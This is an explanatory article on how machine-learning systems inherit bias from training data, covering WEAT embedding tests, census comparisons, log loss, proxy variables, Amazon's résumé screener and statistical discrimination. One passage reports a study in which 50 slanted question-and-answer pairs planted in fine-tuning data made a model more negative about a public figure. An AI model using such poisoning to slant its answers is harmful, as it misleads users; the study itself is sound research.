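# Bias that machine-learning systems inherit from their training data, and how accurate patterns can cause harm

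## Neutral, problematic and accurate associations

A machine-learning system finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, so it picks up the associations in the writing, photographs or past decisions it learns from. An association is a statistical link between two things, such as an occupation and a gender. Some associations are harmless, some are prejudices, and others accurately describe an unequal world. This last kind causes the most argument. Better data can correct a mistake but will only confirm an accurate pattern, and people disagree about whether acting on such a pattern can wrong the people it describes.

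A single system can contain all three kinds of association. In 2014 Pennington, Socher and Manning published GloVe, a program that turns large amounts of text into numbers. In the version built from 840 billion words of web pages, the numbers link flowers with pleasant things. They link names common among African Americans with pleasant things less strongly than names common among European Americans. They also link nursing with women, and most nurses are women. Nobody entered these links by hand. The same procedure extracted them all from the same text, and the numbers don't show which links are prejudices and which are facts.

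### Words as points in space

GloVe produces word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case. The numbers work like map coordinates, but in 300 dimensions instead of two. GloVe computes them by counting which words appear within ten words of each other and then compressing the counts. Words used in similar contexts end up close together. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example that "France" lies near "Austria" and "Italy", and that the step from "England" to "London" runs parallel to the step from "France" to "Paris".

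The usual measure of closeness between two words is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between arrows drawn from the centre of the space to each word. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A single score means little, partly because a word with several senses still gets only one position in the space. Researchers therefore represent each idea with a small set of words and test which of two sets is closer to a given word.

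### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested whether embeddings contain the associations that psychologists find in people. They based their test on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. A person taking the IAT sorts words with two keys, as fast as possible. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and in another they share it with unpleasant ones. People are much quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words, and psychologists treat the gap in reaction time as a measure of how strongly the person links the two ideas. Researchers have long disputed what the gap reveals about the person. The older interpretation is that it exposes unconscious attitudes. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time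 Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a newer interpretation, that the gap mostly reflects which things occur together in the person's surroundings, regardless of what the person believes.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) puts cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say 25 flowers and 25 insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant ones). Each target word *w* gets a score, which is its average similarity to the first attribute set minus its average similarity to the second:

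$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive score for "tulip" means that "tulip" lies closer to the pleasant words. The effect size, *d*, is the gap between the two target sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the target words together:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

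Suppose the flowers averaged 0.10, the insects −0.05, and the standard deviation over all fifty words was 0.10. Then *d* would be 0.15 / 0.10, or 1.5. The largest possible value is 2, which occurs when all the words in one set have the same score and all the words in the other set share a different score. To see whether chance could produce the gap, the test repeatedly reshuffles the target words into two new sets of equal size and counts how often the new gap is bigger than the original.

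Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from the psychologists' studies and used vectors that GloVe's developers had already trained and released, so they had little room to choose materials that would favor their result. They found every association they tested for.

| Words compared | *d* in people (IAT) | *d* in GloVe (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
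| Musical instruments and weapons; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American and African-American names; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names; career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths and arts; male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts; male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental and physical disease; temporary and permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
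| Young and old people's names; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

They repeated the names test with names from a well-known field experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements, changing only the applicant's name, and found that applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer than those with African-American names. In GloVe, which was trained on web text, the European-American names were also more strongly associated with pleasant words, with an effect size (*d*) of 1.50 using one list of pleasant words and 1.28 using a shorter one. The match is only suggestive, because it doesn't show whether the associations in web text had anything to do with the employers' choices.

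The IAT and WEAT effect sizes in the table measure different things, so they do not show that GloVe is two and a half times as sexist about careers as the people who took the IAT. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft by the same researchers (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), gives the fullest explanation. In the IAT, the reaction times come from human subjects. In the WEAT, the "subjects" are words, and the standard deviation in the formula's denominator measures how much eight male names and eight female names differ among themselves. The WEAT in effect measures the average association of everyone who ever wrote on the web, without showing how those writers vary. Those writers also do not represent any particular population, though the draft's results suggest that they lean American. In every row, both columns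 show an association in the same direction, and it is too large to attribute to chance.

Embeddings of this sort are old technology, and results from newer systems are more mixed. Apsel and Jones gave language models lists of words to label, with a man's or a woman's name for instance, and scored fifteen stereotypes on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias in either direction. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 averaged 0.488. When the models reasoned step by step before answering (with OpenAI's o3 standing in for GPT-4.1), the average fell to 0.299. Nearly all of the drop came from the OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Llama's score barely changed. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, had models sort words under pairings that fitted a stereotype and pairings that contradicted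 it. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted career and family words correctly 8.6 percentage points less often when the pairing contradicted the stereotype. For GPT-5 the gap was 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cohen and Kincaid note that finding no gap on this task does not prove a model fair. Abeba Birhane, who wrote the entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, raises the more basic concern that tests designed for human minds can mislead when researchers apply them uncritically to algorithms.

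### Checking the associations against official statistics

None of the tests so far can distinguish a prejudice from a fact, because that requires comparing the embedding with something outside the text. Caliskan and colleagues therefore built a second test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. It scores each word much as the first test does, by how much closer the word is to female words ("she", "woman", "daughter") than to male ones, and then compares the score with a real-world quantity.

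For occupations, the researchers compared each word's gender lean in the embedding with the percentage of workers who are women, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2015. GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations they could not shorten, which left fifty. The correlation was 0.90. For fifty first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly, Jamie and Jordan, the correlation with the sex of the people who have them was 0.84. The researchers suspect it was lower because their newest name data came from the 1990 census. They also repeated the work with word2vec, trained on news articles. The two embeddings' gender scores for occupations correlated at 0.88, so the result is not specific to GloVe.

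A correlation of 0.90 is very high for a program trained only on text, but an embedding could exaggerate all fifty gender gaps and still score 0.90. Correlation measures how closely the occupations fall along a straight line, so doubling the strength of every occupation's gender association would not change it.

Garg and colleagues extended this idea by comparing embeddings with a century of US census data. They measured each occupation's gender lean as the difference between its word's distance to words for women and its distance to words for men. In vectors trained on Google News, women's share of an occupation in 2015 accounted for about half of the variation in its lean (r² = 0.499), and occupations with about equal numbers of men and women had almost no lean. They also used separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990, built from books and other American writing of the time.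 The lean matched women's share of occupations in every decade, though less closely than in the Google News vectors, and it moved towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s as that share rose. The older texts also had a constant tilt towards men, so even an occupation with equal numbers of men and women was closer to the male words.

Only some of what the embedding had learned matched the labour market. To explain the rest, Garg and colleagues used online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. The paper acknowledges that these raters may not represent the American public. Garg and colleagues calculated how far each occupation departed from what its share of women would predict, once for the embedding and once for the ratings. The two sets of departures correlated at 0.811, so where the embedding differed from the census, it mostly differed in the direction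 of popular stereotype. A single number for "nurse" or "carpenter" can therefore contain both an accurate part and a stereotyped part, and no one can separate them without outside data.

The fit was also much poorer for ethnicity. Census shares accounted for 28% of the variation in how occupations leaned towards Hispanic surnames and under 7% for Asian ones. The method did not work for Black Americans, because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans. Some associations, such as those with adjectives, have no census figures to compare them with. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames in the texts of the 1910s included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel"; by the 1990s they included "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive". These lists are good evidence of how American writers described Asian people.

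Caliskan and colleagues describe the associations they found as morally neutral, problematic or "simply veridical", meaning true to the facts. The labels depend on two separate questions, whether an association matches something in the world and whether it does harm. Gender and work fall under both "problematic" and "veridical", because an association can be accurate and still do harm. The link between African-American names and unpleasant words, by contrast, can be accurate only about the attitudes of the people who wrote the text.

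### What "bias" means

Much of the confusion in this field comes from the several meanings of "bias". In machine learning, it can mean prior information that leads a system to prefer one generalisation over another when the examples fit both. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning is impossible without such bias, since any set of examples fits many rules. In statistics, bias means systematic rather than random error, as when a scale always reads two kilos too heavy. In ordinary speech and in law, a biased decision is one that treats somebody unfairly. A lender's model might have no statistical bias and still seem unfair to people. Birhane's encyclopedia entry reports that even specialists have no agreed definition, and that some critics find the term too abstract, a polite word for what they would call racism or misogyny.

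Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, try to unify the different senses of "bias". Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define it as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A biased coin, for example, breaks the symmetry between heads and tails. On this view bias is bad only for some further reason, and they offer three: it makes a representation less accurate, it distributes something unfairly, or it departs from a proper way of reasoning. They prefer this definition to the simpler "deviation from a standard", which would count every crime as a bias.

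The definition brings some clarity, but its application depends largely on which symmetry is "contextually relevant". GloVe's vector for "nurse" breaks the symmetry between men and women but preserves the symmetry between the embedding and the labour statistics. If the second symmetry is the relevant one, a gender-neutral vector would be biased. Waters and Honenberger accept this. They write that a model built to measure a lopsided reality ought in general to be lopsided to the same extent, though using that model to make decisions about people may still be unfair. The dispute over accurate associations is largely about which symmetry is relevant, and a definition cannot settle that.

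Caliskan and colleagues had similarly, but more simply, defined bias as prior information, which any intelligent system needs. They call biases "stereotyped" when they come from parts of human culture known to lead to harm, and they call actions based on those biases "prejudiced". Their 2016 draft gives the example of the gender associations of occupations, which would be a bad basis for judging job applicants but exactly the right information for a historian working out from old job advertisements whether men or women held the posts. Mainly for this reason, they doubt in the draft that it is wise to edit such associations out of embeddings. In this broad sense, any regularity learned from data is a bias, so unfair or harmful biases need an adjective to distinguish them from the rest.

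### World, data and model

Whether an association is accurate depends on what it is compared with, so we need to distinguish three distributions. The world distribution is how often something is true in reality, the data distribution is how often it is true in the records a system learns from, and the model distribution is how often it is true in the system's output. In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, an example used in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019). Suppose, with invented figures, that women appeared in 4% of the web photographs labelled "CEO" and in 1% of the top results of an image search. The drop from 5% to 4% arose in the records, and the drop from 4% to 1% arose in the search engine. The two gaps can also run in opposite directions and cancel, so a model's output may match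 the world because two errors offset each other.

Even if a search engine's results for "CEO" accurately show 5% women, it may be unclear whether they should. Suresh and Guttag leave that decision to the people the results affect, and note that Google had already changed its results to include a higher proportion of women. They call the problem historical bias, which can arise even when sampling and measurement are perfect. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction. They call a mismatch between the data and the world statistical bias, and use "societal bias" for objectionable social arrangements that the data accurately reflect. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) illustrates societal bias with redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to neighbourhoods because of who lived there. A perfect record of where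 Americans live would match the world as it is, but not as it would have been without that discrimination.

An association is accurate, as the term is used here, if it matches the world at a given time. A statistician can check this, and an association can stop being accurate, as the occupational associations of the 1950s have. Accuracy doesn't settle whether using an association is justified, because an association can be both accurate and harmful.

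The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She fixes the problem by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague whose hiring model marks women down adds many more female candidates to his data, but nothing changes, because the model learned from human assessors' ratings and the new candidates come with the same kind of ratings.

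Experts can disagree about which gap they are looking at. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool learned from hiring records that favoured men, and it marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a pure case of accurate data about an unjust world, which no data-quality programme could correct. Waters and Honenberger class it partly as an error, since the tool wrongly linked gender with being qualified. Both descriptions can be right, because the records were accurate about whom Amazon had hired but were a poor guide to who would do the job well. The tool treated them as if they showed who would do the job well.

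### Two kinds of harm

The associations in GloVe can cause harm when someone builds them into a product. Researchers sort this harm into two kinds, following Barocas and colleagues (2017). Allocative harm is the loss of an opportunity or a resource, such as a loan, a job or a flat. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or distorted way. Suresh and Guttag illustrate both with a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when someone searches for African-American names. The harm is allocative if a lender sees the advertisements and turns an applicant down. Even if no lender sees them, they spread a stereotype, which is a representational harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) points out that language and image systems mostly cause representational harm, because their outputs shape beliefs about a group more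 often than they allocate opportunities or resources.

The distinction matters for accurate associations because the same association can cause both kinds of harm, or neither, depending on where it is used. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", but in 2016 Google Translate turned a pair of Turkish sentences about a doctor and a nurse into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested all fifty of their occupations and found that each word's gender association in the embedding almost perfectly predicted the pronoun in the translation. "She" is more likely to be correct for a nurse, but it is wrong for every nurse who is a man, and a reader of the English cannot tell that the pronoun was a guess.

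## How training copies the patterns in data

A language model produces text one word at a time, computing the probability of every possible next word at each step. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which companies then refine in further stages called post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to data. The whole purpose of pretraining is to copy the patterns in the text.

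### Log loss

Training requires a measure of how bad each prediction was. The usual measure is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Suppose that the phrase "the nurse said that" occurs many times in a corpus, and that the next word is "she" 88% of the time and "he" 12% of the time. (The figures are invented, and they ignore all the other words that could come next.) Write *f* for the share of "she" in the data, here 0.88, and *q* for the probability that the model gives to "she". The average loss over all these sentences is

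$$L(q) = -f\ln q-(1-f)\ln(1-q)$$

A model that treats the two pronouns as equally likely has a loss of 0.693. A model that predicts 0.88 has a loss of 0.367. Going higher makes things worse again: at 0.99 the loss is 0.561, because the sentences with "he" now cost so much, and at 1 it is infinite. The slope of the curve shows that this is no accident of the numbers:

$$L'(q) = \frac{q-f}{q(1-q)}$$

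The slope is negative when *q* is below *f*, positive when *q* is above *f*, and zero only when the two are equal. So the loss is lowest when the prediction *q* equals *f*, the frequency in the data. The same result holds when the model chooses among fifty thousand words instead of two.

The training program starts from arbitrary parameters and, rather than solving this equation, takes many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A model computes *q* from a raw score, and the slope of the loss with respect to that score is *q* − *f*. At *q* = 0.5 the slope is −0.38, so the next step raises the score for "she". At *q* = 0.88 the slope is zero, and the steps that raise the score balance those that lower it.

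The remaining loss of 0.367 reflects uncertainty in the text itself, which no prediction from those four words can remove. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls log loss a coverage metric, because a model can reach a low loss only by covering as much of the data's distribution as possible. A base model therefore can't ignore the nurses who are men, and training pushes it to give them their 12%. (What the model then writes is another matter, since software that always picks the likeliest word would write "she" every time.)

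Real models only approximate this ideal. Many phrases occur once or never in the training text, so the same parameters have to serve many similar phrases. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the training distribution exactly would take an impractical amount of data, and they prove that even error-free text leads to a base model that makes errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the base model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays. By contrast, training should copy a link such as the one between nurses and "she" well, because the text contains a great many examples of it.

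GloVe, the word-embedding program, minimises a different quantity, the squared gap between its prediction and the logarithm of how often two words occur together. It too reproduces the patterns in its corpus. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, checked this for a version of word2vec and found that, on average, training made most words no more gendered than they already were in the text. Stereotyped words such as "nurse" were an exception and became more gendered.

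### What the loss leaves out

The loss depends only on *f* and *q*. The share of "she" might be 0.88 because most nurses are women, because novelists tend to write nurses as women, or because someone filled the corpus with propaganda. Training would push the model's probability towards 0.88 in all three cases.

In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) compare two patterns that a system might learn from data: the association between smoking and cancer, which is useful knowledge, and the idea that girls like pink and boys like blue, which is a stereotype we might prefer to leave out. They argue that a learning algorithm has no general way to distinguish the two, because the difference depends on social norms and moral judgments. Even a false pattern can help a language model predict text, because writers who share a false belief tend to repeat it in what they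 write.

A model can also lower its loss by learning patterns that have no bearing on the person in the sentence. In four base models, Chen, West and Gonen (*Guilt by Association*, 2026) measured how sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" changed the odds of the next word being "she" rather than "he", compared with neutral sentences. The odds of the stereotyped gender rose by a factor of about 2.2 on average when the person engaged with a stereotyped thing, such as by shopping at the store, and by about 1.9 when the thing was merely nearby. Walking past a cosmetics store is almost no evidence of someone's gender, but cosmetics stores and women appear together in text, and that is enough to shift the prediction. The prompts were short and artificial, so the effect could differ in longer passages.

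### Deleting the protected attribute

The same arithmetic applies to a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay. Even if the bank deletes the column for a protected attribute, such as race or sex, to keep the model from using it, other columns often carry the same information.

In a hypothetical example, 90% of one group of 1,000 borrowers repay their loans, and 80% of a second group of 1,000 do. Four-fifths of the first group live in postcode A, and four-fifths of the second live in postcode B. Repayment depends only on the group, not on the postcode.

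| | Postcode A | Postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 800 people, 720 repay | 200 people, 180 repay |
| Second group | 200 people, 160 repay | 800 people, 640 repay |
| Both groups | 1,000 people, 880 repay | 1,000 people, 820 repay |

A model that has only the postcode will predict 88% in A and 82% in B, since those are the frequencies in its data. The first group's average score is then 86.8% (four-fifths of 88 plus one-fifth of 82), and the second group's is 83.2%. The model therefore reproduces 3.6 points of the original 10-point gap, even though it had no data on which group each person belonged to.

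The model learns to use the postcode because it lowers the loss. Predicting 85% for everybody gives an average log loss of 0.4227, and using the postcode reduces it to 0.4192. Using the group itself would reduce it to 0.4127, and adding the postcode would then not lower it further. The postcode is a proxy because it helps only by standing in for the deleted column.

The more segregated the postcodes are, the more of the gap returns. The share that returns is the square of the difference between the two groups' chances of living in A. Here that is (0.8 − 0.2)², or 36%. If 95% of each group lived in its own postcode, 81% of the gap would return.

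Deleting the group column also changes who gets an inaccurate score. A member of the first group who lives in B has a 90% chance of repaying but gets a score of 82%, while a member of the second group who lives in A has an 80% chance and gets 88%. The scores are therefore not calibrated, because the same score no longer corresponds to the same chance of repaying in each group. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that, under reasonable conditions, a score whose loss is close to the lowest possible is also close to calibrated within each group. They also proved that, as its loss falls towards that minimum, the score departs further from two rival standards of fairness, equal scores across groups and equal error rates. In the loan example, a model with the group column would be calibrated and would keep the full 10-point gap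 between the groups. Deleting the column loses the calibration and still leaves the groups with unequal scores.

One postcode is a crude proxy, but real datasets contain hundreds of columns that a model can combine. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they were writing. A browsing history contains many such clues. Suppose each clue follows a bell curve in both groups, with the averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and that the clues are independent. A model using one clue would identify a person's group correctly 54% of the time. With a hundred clues it would be right 84% of the time, and with four hundred, 98% of the time, so it could reconstruct the deleted column almost perfectly.

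Deleting the proxies as well is difficult because many of them are also relevant to the decision. The age at which someone started programming correlates with gender, as Barocas and colleagues note, but it also indicates how much experience the applicant has.

### Amazon's résumé screener

When a system reproduces its examples, whoever chooses them largely decides what it will produce. The best-known case is a hiring tool that Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on interviews with five people familiar with it. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, wanted software to search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, covering some 50,000 terms from past candidates'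 résumés. Those résumés came from ten years of applications, mostly from men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They also gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs more common among male engineers, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the terms it had found neutrally, but with 50,000 columns of data, the models could still use other terms as proxies for gender, just as a model can use postcodes as a proxy for a characteristic it isn't given.

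The fact that most of the résumés came from men would not alone make the models disfavour women. The effect also depends on which résumés the hires' are compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that women are a tenth of past hires and that a fifth of women's résumés contain the word "women's", so the word appears on 2% of the hires' résumés. If the developers train a model to distinguish those hires from people on the web at large, half of them women, the word appears on 10% of the comparison résumés and becomes strong evidence against a candidate. If they instead compare the same hires with rejected applicants, of whom women are also a tenth, the word appears on 2% of both sets and has no effect. It is unclear from Dastin's account what comparison Amazon's models made, or whether past recruiters' own preferences shaped the labels.

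The project had other problems besides gender bias. The people Dastin interviewed said the tool often recommended unqualified candidates, with almost random results, and that executives had lost hope in it by the start of 2017, when the company disbanded the team. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can pick up a gender pattern nobody asked for, but we can infer little from it about how many women lost a job as a result.

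### Tracing an association to its documents

Amazon's engineers could see which words their models penalised. Finding out which documents produced an association is harder. The direct method is to remove one document, retrain the model from scratch and see whether the association weakens, but repeating this for every article in a large newspaper archive is impractical.

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimated how removing each document from a corpus would change a GloVe model's score on the Word Embedding Association Test. To avoid retraining the model for each document, they used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how a model's parameters would shift if part of the training data were removed. They held everything constant except the word vectors, which let them estimate the shift for each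 word separately and made the calculation fast enough to cover a whole corpus.

Their main corpus was twenty years of *New York Times* articles, in which science words were associated more with male words and arts words more with female words, with an effect size of 1.14. To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained the embedding. Across their experiments, the predicted and real changes agreed almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985). Most articles had hardly any effect, but removing the 1,000 that contributed most to the association, 0.07% of the archive, reversed it. Removing 10,000, still under 1%, cut the corresponding effect in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the researchers had chosen the articles for their effect on GloVe.

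The articles that most strengthened the association were mainly about the work of male scientists and engineers. They included obituaries and a report headed "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences" that listed almost only men. One of the articles that most weakened it was about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy. Even without a prejudiced author, an accurate list of new academy members strengthens the association as much as a sexist editorial would, and perhaps more. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones, so searching for the test words would have missed them.

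The 0.07% figure probably makes the association look more fragile than it is. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and a few documents can greatly change a rare word's vector. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the test open to manipulation. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when the word lists are very short, the choice of words can reverse the result. In their example, "door" comes out as more male than "curtain" when the comparison words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Brunet's lists were longer, but part of the reversal still comes from the test rather than from the newspaper's coverage of women in science.

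### Tracing in large language models

Influence functions are less reliable in large language models, where the mathematical assumptions behind them usually fail. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions could pick out training sentences known to contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They trained one model on a corpus that included these sentences and another on the same corpus with every such sentence removed. On average the examples with high scores were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. The models were small, and the test did not cover stereotypes.

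Other attempts to remove a behaviour by deleting its sources have also had less success than Brunet's. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports an experiment on toxic language in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Retraining the model after deleting up to a tenth of its training data, chosen by standard influence functions, cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the data cut it by a third. Toxicity in freely generated text is a much broader measure than the positions of a few dozen words, which may explain much of the difference.

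Small numbers of examples can still matter a good deal in the later stages of training, where there is less data to outweigh them. *f-INE* (2025) reports that adding 50 slanted question-and-answer pairs about a public figure to a clean fine-tuning set made the model's answers about that person more negative. One of the planted answers correctly says that Joe Biden proposed rejoining the Paris climate agreement, then slants this fact by adding that critics suspect the move was more about optics.

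A cruder method is to count mentions of groups in the training text. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents software that finds mentions of demographic groups in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and classifies how favourably the text portrays them. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares counts of this kind with the output of OLMo 7B, a model whose developers have published its entire pretraining corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers took a sample of 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women were scarcer in the text than in the American workforce. When the base model wrote about the same occupations, its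 gender proportions closely followed Dolma's rather than the workforce's, as expected from the log-loss argument, though women were slightly scarcer still.

OLMo wrote about women much more often after developers fine-tuned it on example conversations. A further version, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, over-represented women in most occupations. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the post-training data explain this, because the example conversations were more balanced than Dolma, with 61% male words and 39% female.

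That explanation does not work for a later generation of the model. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 after each stage of training for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the workers' gender. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those for the base model, and after the last stage they were 3.14 times. If half of the base model's characters had been women, the last increase would bring the share to 76%. Yet female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the fine-tuning data, and mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. Part of the first increase may come from the prompt, which had to be worded differently for the base model. The later versions all had the same prompt, and the odds still rose from one to the next, though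 the margins of error overlap.

In both OLMo 7B and OLMo 3, post-training raised the number of women overall but kept the stereotyped ranking of occupations. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics the least likely. Simple counts explain the base model well, but nobody has yet shown which examples caused the increase during post-training.

### Inherited bias among other sources of harm

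Copying patterns in data is only one way a system can do harm. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021) distinguishes seven sources, arranged by the stage of a project at which each arises.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data reflect the world accurately, but the world leads to a harmful model | Word embeddings that link nurses with women |
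| Representation bias | The sample has too few of some kinds of people | ImageNet, a photo collection with about 45% of its images from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one, or a worse one for some groups | Arrests as a measure of crime |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | Song lyrics in Chicago teenagers' tweets that software reads as threats |
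| Learning bias | A design choice widens gaps in performance | Compressing a model, which costs most accuracy on rare cases |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the system will serve | Face benchmarks with under 8% dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its intended purpose | Crime-prediction scores that help to set the length of a sentence |

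The first three sources affect the data before training starts, and the log-loss argument applies to all of them. Training reproduces patterns equally faithfully whether they come from an unequal world, a lopsided sample, flawed labels or text that earlier models wrote. The other four sources come from later choices about the model, its tests and its use, so any of them could affect a system even if its data had no flaws. The categories overlap, and one system can have several of these problems at once. Amazon's tool plausibly had at least the first three.

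Historical bias leaves no mistake in the data to correct, but Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers may be able to counter it by over-sampling or under-sampling, so that the data no longer match the world. In the nurse example, developers could keep only 12 of every 88 sentences with "she". The loss would then be lowest at 0.5 instead of 0.88, so training would push the model there. If 88% of nurses are women, the new model would underestimate their share.

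## The case for accuracy as the standard

A developer who rebalances data in this way deliberately makes the model less accurate. Many economists, statisticians and philosophers think that is usually a mistake. In their view, a system that predicts correctly for every group is not unfair to any of them, even if its predictions are very unequal. They see bias as a kind of error that should be fixed with better data and better prediction. If one group repays fewer loans because its members have less savings, they consider the unequal savings to be the injustice, and removing the difference in repayment from a model's predictions will not change that.

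### Statistical discrimination

The argument goes back to economists who were trying to explain discrimination, not to defend it. In 1957 Gary Becker described it as a taste. Some employers dislike a group enough to turn down good workers from it, even though this costs them money. That left a puzzle, since rivals without the taste could hire those workers and do better. Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973 offered another explanation, in which the employer has no prejudice and only wants to make money. The employer can't observe how good an applicant will be at the job. A test gives some indication, and so does the applicant's group, if the groups differ on average. An employer who uses the group as well as the test is practising statistical discrimination. (Arrow also pointed out that an employer's belief about a group can make itself true.)

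Phelps's formula combines the two pieces of information:

$$\text{estimate} = r \times \text{test score} + (1-r)\times\text{group average}$$

The reliability of the test, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores within a group that comes from real differences in ability rather than luck. The employer can ignore the group if the test is perfect (*r* = 1), but has only the group average to go on if the test is worthless (*r* = 0).

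Suppose the reliability is 0.6, the two groups average 100 and 90, and one applicant from each group scores 110. The estimate for the applicant from the first group is 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 100, or 106. The estimate for the applicant from the second group is 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90, or 102.

Both estimates are correct on average, although it looks plainly unfair that the second applicant did just as well on the test and gets a lower one. People who score well on an imperfect test have usually had some luck, and a score of 110 takes more luck in a group that averages 90. If the employer hired a hundred people from the second group who had scored 110, their average ability would be about 102.

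An employer who refused to consider the group would rate the first applicant too low and the second too high, like the bank that deleted its group column.

Under the same formula, an employer can reduce the effect of group membership by getting better information about each applicant. The gap between the two applicants is four points because the test is poor. If the reliability rose to 0.9, their estimates would be 109 and 108, and with a perfect test both would be 110.

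Phelps considered a second case, in which the groups have the same average but the test is less reliable for one of them. If both groups average 100 and the test's reliability is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second, applicants who score 110 get estimates of 108 and 104, and those who score 90 get 92 and 96. The test underestimates the strongest members of the second group and overestimates the weakest. If only the top candidates get jobs, the second group gets fewer of them even though it is just as able. Here too, the obvious remedy is a better test.

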